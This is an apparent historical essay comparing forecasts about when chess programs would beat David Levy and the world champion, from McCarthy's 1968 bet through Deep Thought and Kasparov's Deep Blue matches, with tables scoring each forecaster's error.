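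## How the chess forecasts turned out

Deep Thought beat Levy in December 1989, later than both McCarthy and Papert had forecast. According to Levy and Newborn, McCarthy told Levy in August 1968 that a program would beat him within ten years. It took twenty-one, so McCarthy was eleven years too early. In about 1969, Papert was ready to bet on five years, which put Levy's defeat around 1974, fifteen years too early.

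Levy did much better on the same question. In 1973 he wrote that he would clearly win the bet, and would still win it if it ran for another ten years. That extension would have ended in August 1988, sixteen months before he lost to Deep Thought. He was right again in 1979, when he told McCracken that he could keep beating the programs for another five years.

Professional bookmakers took bets on the London match and on each game. Jansen, who relayed Deep Thought's moves, later wrote in a post quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki that the odds before the match strongly favoured the "Man", but he gave no figures. Bettors had some reason to back Levy. He had never lost a match to a program, Kasparov had just beaten Deep Thought easily, and in March Keene had passed on Michie's argument that the machine might still be vulnerable to Levy's style. But going by the ratings, Deep Thought would have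 been a slight favourite even against Levy as he was in 1978, and he had hardly played since.

Some people in the field were surprised too. Marsland and Schaeffer, who edited a book on computer chess with a preface by Thompson (1990), wrote in its foreword that Levy had lost more decisively than most had imagined.

Levy told the Computer History Museum in 2005 that he had known his prospects against Deep Thought were "pretty bleak" and had predicted the 4–0 defeat. The only evidence for the prediction is his own memory, sixteen years after the match. If he did predict the score, he was a little lucky, since even a much stronger player was far from certain to win all four games.

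| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | 1968 | A program beats Levy by August 1978 | December 1989 | 11 years too early |
| Papert | About 1969 | A program beats Levy within five years | December 1989 | About 15 years too early |
| Levy | 1973 | No program beats him by August 1988 | December 1989 | None |
| Levy | 1979 | No program beats him for five years | December 1989 | None |
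| Bettors | 1989 | Levy is the favourite in London | Levy lost 0–4 | Wrong winner |
| Levy, as he recalled in 2005 | 1989 | He loses 0–4 | Levy lost 0–4 | None |

### Forecasts about stronger players

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known chess forecast in 1958, in the journal *Operations Research*. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* reports their prediction that a digital computer would be world champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition." The rules did keep computers out, since FIDE gave them no titles, but the forecast would have failed anyway because the best programs in 1968 were well below master strength.

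Levy, by contrast, underestimated chess programs. In 1973 he was "tempted to speculate" that no program would gain the International Master title before the turn of the century, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. His guess about the title was literally correct, because machines could not hold titles, but a program had reached that strength by 1988. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives 2400 as the FIDE rating required for the title. Deep Thought's American rating in 1988 was 2551, or about 2400 on the FIDE scale if Levy was right that the two scales were 150 points apart.

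In his 1979 Omni interview, which Afflictor excerpts, Levy was "absolutely sure" that a computer would eventually win the world title, though ten years earlier he would have called the idea nonsense. He expected computers to be perhaps a hundred thousand or a million times faster within a decade. Chess machines sped up far less. Levy's figure of two million positions a move is about 11,000 a second at three minutes a move, and Deep Thought beat him with 750,000 a second, only about 70 times as many.

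In 1984, experts on a panel at a computing conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988, a journalist in Paris asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and he offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulties. Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

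That game made programmers more confident. By March 1989 Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech project, had predicted that computers would outplay the world champion within four years. Hsu and colleagues wrote in October 1990 that their next machine might prevail "perhaps as soon as 1992." They expected a thousandfold gain in speed to raise its rating to about 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record. Kasparov conceded that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

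The broadest set of forecasts comes from the world computer championship in Edmonton in May 1989, where 43 computer scientists and strong players gave the year they expected a program to beat the world champion. Levy and Newborn published the answers in a 1991 book, and *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a Usenet discussion, summarizes them. The mean was 2005, leaving out those who answered "never", and the median was apparently 2000. Hsu said 1994, Robert Hyatt of the Cray Blitz team said 2000, and Levy said 2014.

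Hyatt joined the discussion in 1993 and moved his own estimate back to between 2010 and 2020. He had spent two years on the problem of isolated passed pawns, which have no friendly pawns beside them and no enemy pawns to stop them. Hyatt could usually tell whether such a pawn would win or lose the game, but his program could not search far enough ahead to find out. He thought general rules for judging such pawns would not be good enough against Kasparov.

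Another contributor, Steven Edwards, bet $50 in 1985 that a program would reach an American rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and Hitech did so about a year early. He then went double or nothing on a program reaching world champion status by the end of 1995, either by rating or by beating the champion in a match.

### Deep Blue's two matches

Hsu, Anantharaman and Campbell had moved to IBM, where Deep Thought's successor became Deep Blue. Levy helped arrange its first match with Kasparov. In 1995 he settled the terms with Kasparov's agent, drafted the contract and took it to Hong Kong, where IBM signed it during that year's world computer championship.

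Before Kasparov played Deep Blue in a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996, Levy told *Popular Science* that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and said he would stake his own life on it. Deep Blue won the first game. Chabris reports in *The Last Human Champion?* that Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who advised the IBM team, compared the mood backstage to mission control during a moon landing. Kasparov recovered to win the match 4–2, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 120 points.

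Levy later guessed that Deep Blue had been 150 to 200 rating points weaker than Kasparov. With a 200-point lead, Kasparov would have had at most a 19 per cent chance of winning all six games (0.76 to the sixth power), and with a 150-point lead, at most 12 per cent. By that estimate, Levy had been far too confident about the score.

The rematch took place in New York in May 1997, and Kasparov won the first game. In the second, Deep Blue slowly outplayed him in a closed Ruy Lopez, which Levy considered the kind of long-range struggle that programs could never handle when he was playing them. Levy credited the IBM team's preparation for that opening. Kasparov resigned in a position that analysts later judged a draw, and he suspected that a grandmaster had been helping the machine. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, Levy thought, Kasparov was so shaken that he played two well-known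 opening moves in the wrong order, and Deep Blue won quickly. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov settles the forecasts about a match with the champion, but is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. If two equal players draw half their games, each has a 39 per cent chance of winning a six-game match. A player 50 rating points weaker would still win about one match in five. Chabris (1997) called Deep Blue one of the greatest players of all time. Crocker (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, objected that IBM had built it to beat one man and that it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for the title. Levy (1997) ranked it among the world's top four, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, and in 2005 he still thought Kasparov had been slightly stronger.

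### Levy's straight line

Levy had also made a more mechanical forecast in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (1986). He collected the results of programs in events against people and calculated a performance rating for each. He then plotted these ratings by year, fitted a straight line to them, and extended it to the world champion's level.

A straight-line forecast is reasonable if computers speed up by a steady percentage each year, because that speedup adds plies, and with them rating points, at a steady rate.

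Two well-known results are enough for a rough version. A program called Mac Hack reached the standard of an average tournament player, about 1500, in 1966, and Belle reached 2203 in 1983. That is a gain of 703 points in 17 years, or 41 a year, which gives

year = 1983 + (champion's rating − 2203) / 41

The predicted year is 1997 if the champion is rated 2800 and 2000 if he is rated 2900. If the American and FIDE scales differed by 150 points, using American ratings for the programs and a FIDE rating for the champion would also move the prediction nearly four years earlier.

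Accounts differ on the year Levy's own extrapolation gave. He told the Computer History Museum that it was 1997 and that his prediction was "spot on." Whitley, drawing on the 1991 book, wrote in a 1993 post that Levy's 1986 extrapolation used results from 1967 to 1985 and gave 1994. The original year is more likely to be 1994, because Whitley was writing before anyone knew the outcome, while Levy was recalling a nineteen-year-old forecast that he would naturally have liked to be exact. Levy may also have been thinking of a later version, since he published further articles on the subject in 1994 and 1995, which the Chessprogramming wiki lists as *Straight on to Kasparov* and *Extrapolation and Speculation*.

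Even if the line pointed to 1994, it was only three years off. Later data support steady progress. In *Agony to ecstasy*, Moravec (1998) plots program ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average of about 46 points a year. His curve is not independent proof, however, because he drew it after the event and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports finding no source for his numbers.

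Levy did not trust his line. Three years after drawing it, he gave 2014 as his forecast in the Edmonton survey. If the line crossed the champion's level in 1997, it would have put the best program perhaps 50 points behind Kasparov in early 1996. That gap predicts a score of about 3½–2½ to Kasparov, far from 6–0.

Levy doubted Deep Blue again before the rematch. He explained that he had spent many years hearing people "predicting progress faster than it came", and he did not believe that IBM could improve the machine enough in a year and a quarter. The same experience may explain his answers in 1989 and 1996, though he did not say so. McCarthy and Papert had based their forecasts on confidence in their field, so it was fair for Levy to learn from them to distrust predictions of fast progress. But his own projection was based on what programs had already done against people, so other people's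 optimism was no reason to discount it.

### Too early and too late

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | Computer is world champion by 1968 | 1997 | 29 years too early |
| Levy | 1973 | No program is an IM before 2000 | IM strength by 1988 | 11 years too late, going by strength |
| Edwards | 1985 | Program rated 2400 by the end of 1990 | About 1989 | None |
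| Levy's line | 1986 | Program reaches champion's level in 1994 (or 1997) | 1997 | 3 years too early (or none) |
| Kasparov | 1988 | No grandmaster loses to a computer before 2000 | November 1988 | 11 years too late |
| Berliner | By March 1989 | Program outplays champion within four years | 1997 | 4 years too early |
| Hsu | 1989 | Program beats champion in 1994 | 1997 | 3 years too early |
| Edmonton median | 1989 | Program beats champion in 2000 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
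| Levy | 1989 | Program beats champion in 2014 | 1997 | 17 years too late |
| Edwards | About 1990 | Program has champion status by the end of 1995 | 1997 | Just over 1 year too early |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Program beats champion, perhaps by 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Hyatt | 1993 | Program beats champion in 2010–2020 | 1997 | 13 to 23 years too late |
| Levy | 1996 | Kasparov can win 6–0 | Kasparov won 4–2 | Right winner, wrong score |

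Most researchers expected machines to win sooner than they did, while the two chess masters, Levy and Kasparov, overestimated how long machines would take to beat players stronger than Levy. The main exception was Hyatt, who knew the programs as well as anyone. He based his date on a problem he had not solved, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov anyway.

One case cannot establish a general rule about who forecasts too early or too late. All the forecasts about the champion depend on a single event, so their errors are not independent. If Kasparov had not lost in New York, every early forecast would look worse and every late one better. People also tend to remember and repeat the forecasts that missed by a lot, so this list is not a fair sample.

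### What a match could measure

A challenge match gives a clear result, but it may take place some time after a program is first able to win. Levy played no match for the prize between April 1984 and December 1989. Deep Thought beat Larsen thirteen months before it met Levy, and it could probably have beaten Levy then too. McCarthy's forecast would still have been about ten years too early. The delay matters more for Levy's claim that he would be safe until August 1988. Deep Thought reached its full speed that month, so he might have lost a match that summer if anyone had organised one.

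The champion could have delayed the result for much longer by refusing to play a match. Paul Rubin, a contributor to the 1993 discussion, correctly guessed that a program would win a single game from the champion in 1996, but he also guessed that no program would ever win a match. He thought the champion would have no reason to agree to a match after losing a game to machines that were clearly improving. Kasparov agreed to two matches, and IBM paid him well to play them.

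The shortage of challengers delayed Levy's defeat, but his age and lack of practice brought it forward. A program had to beat the player he was in 1989, who was probably much weaker than the one McCarthy had in mind. Results against many opponents are a better measure of a program's strength, and Levy based his line on them.

### McCarthy and brute force

The bet also did not specify how the program should play. When McCarthy sent Levy his cheque in 1978, he enclosed a friendly letter saying he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy and was sorry that the real progress had come from brute force, which Levy called "a fairly dumb way" of choosing moves.

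The bet concerned only results. McCarthy would have won if a brute-force program had beaten Levy in Toronto, and he lost because no program had done so. His regret therefore does not excuse the forecast, and he does not seem to have offered it as an excuse. But it does show that the bet was narrower than the question that interested him, which was whether programs would learn to reason about chess.

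Levy felt much the same. He told Omni in 1979 that it would be "very unfortunate" if a program became world champion by brute force, and that he would much prefer one that examined a few continuations intelligently. That spring McCarthy (1979) wrote to Monty Newborn, copying Levy, to propose requirements for programs entering the annual American tournament. He hoped the requirements would raise the scientific level and teach the public how the programs differed from human thought.

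McCarthy had not changed his mind by November 1981, when a Usenet contributor talked to him over dinner. The contributor's post, *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), added, citing Thompson, that progress through brute force might recently have stalled. If it had, it soon resumed, because Thompson's own program, Belle, became a master two years later. In his 1990 preface, Thompson described the strongest programs as intensive applications of technology and known techniques.

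McCarthy's distinction had become less sharp by then. Deep Thought relied on speed, but it also chose which lines to search more deeply, and Hsu and colleagues wrote that pure brute force had ended with ChipTest's victory in 1987. Deep Thought still examined far more positions than McCarthy wanted. After Deep Blue's win, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, so that a program could win only by making better use of the positions it examined.
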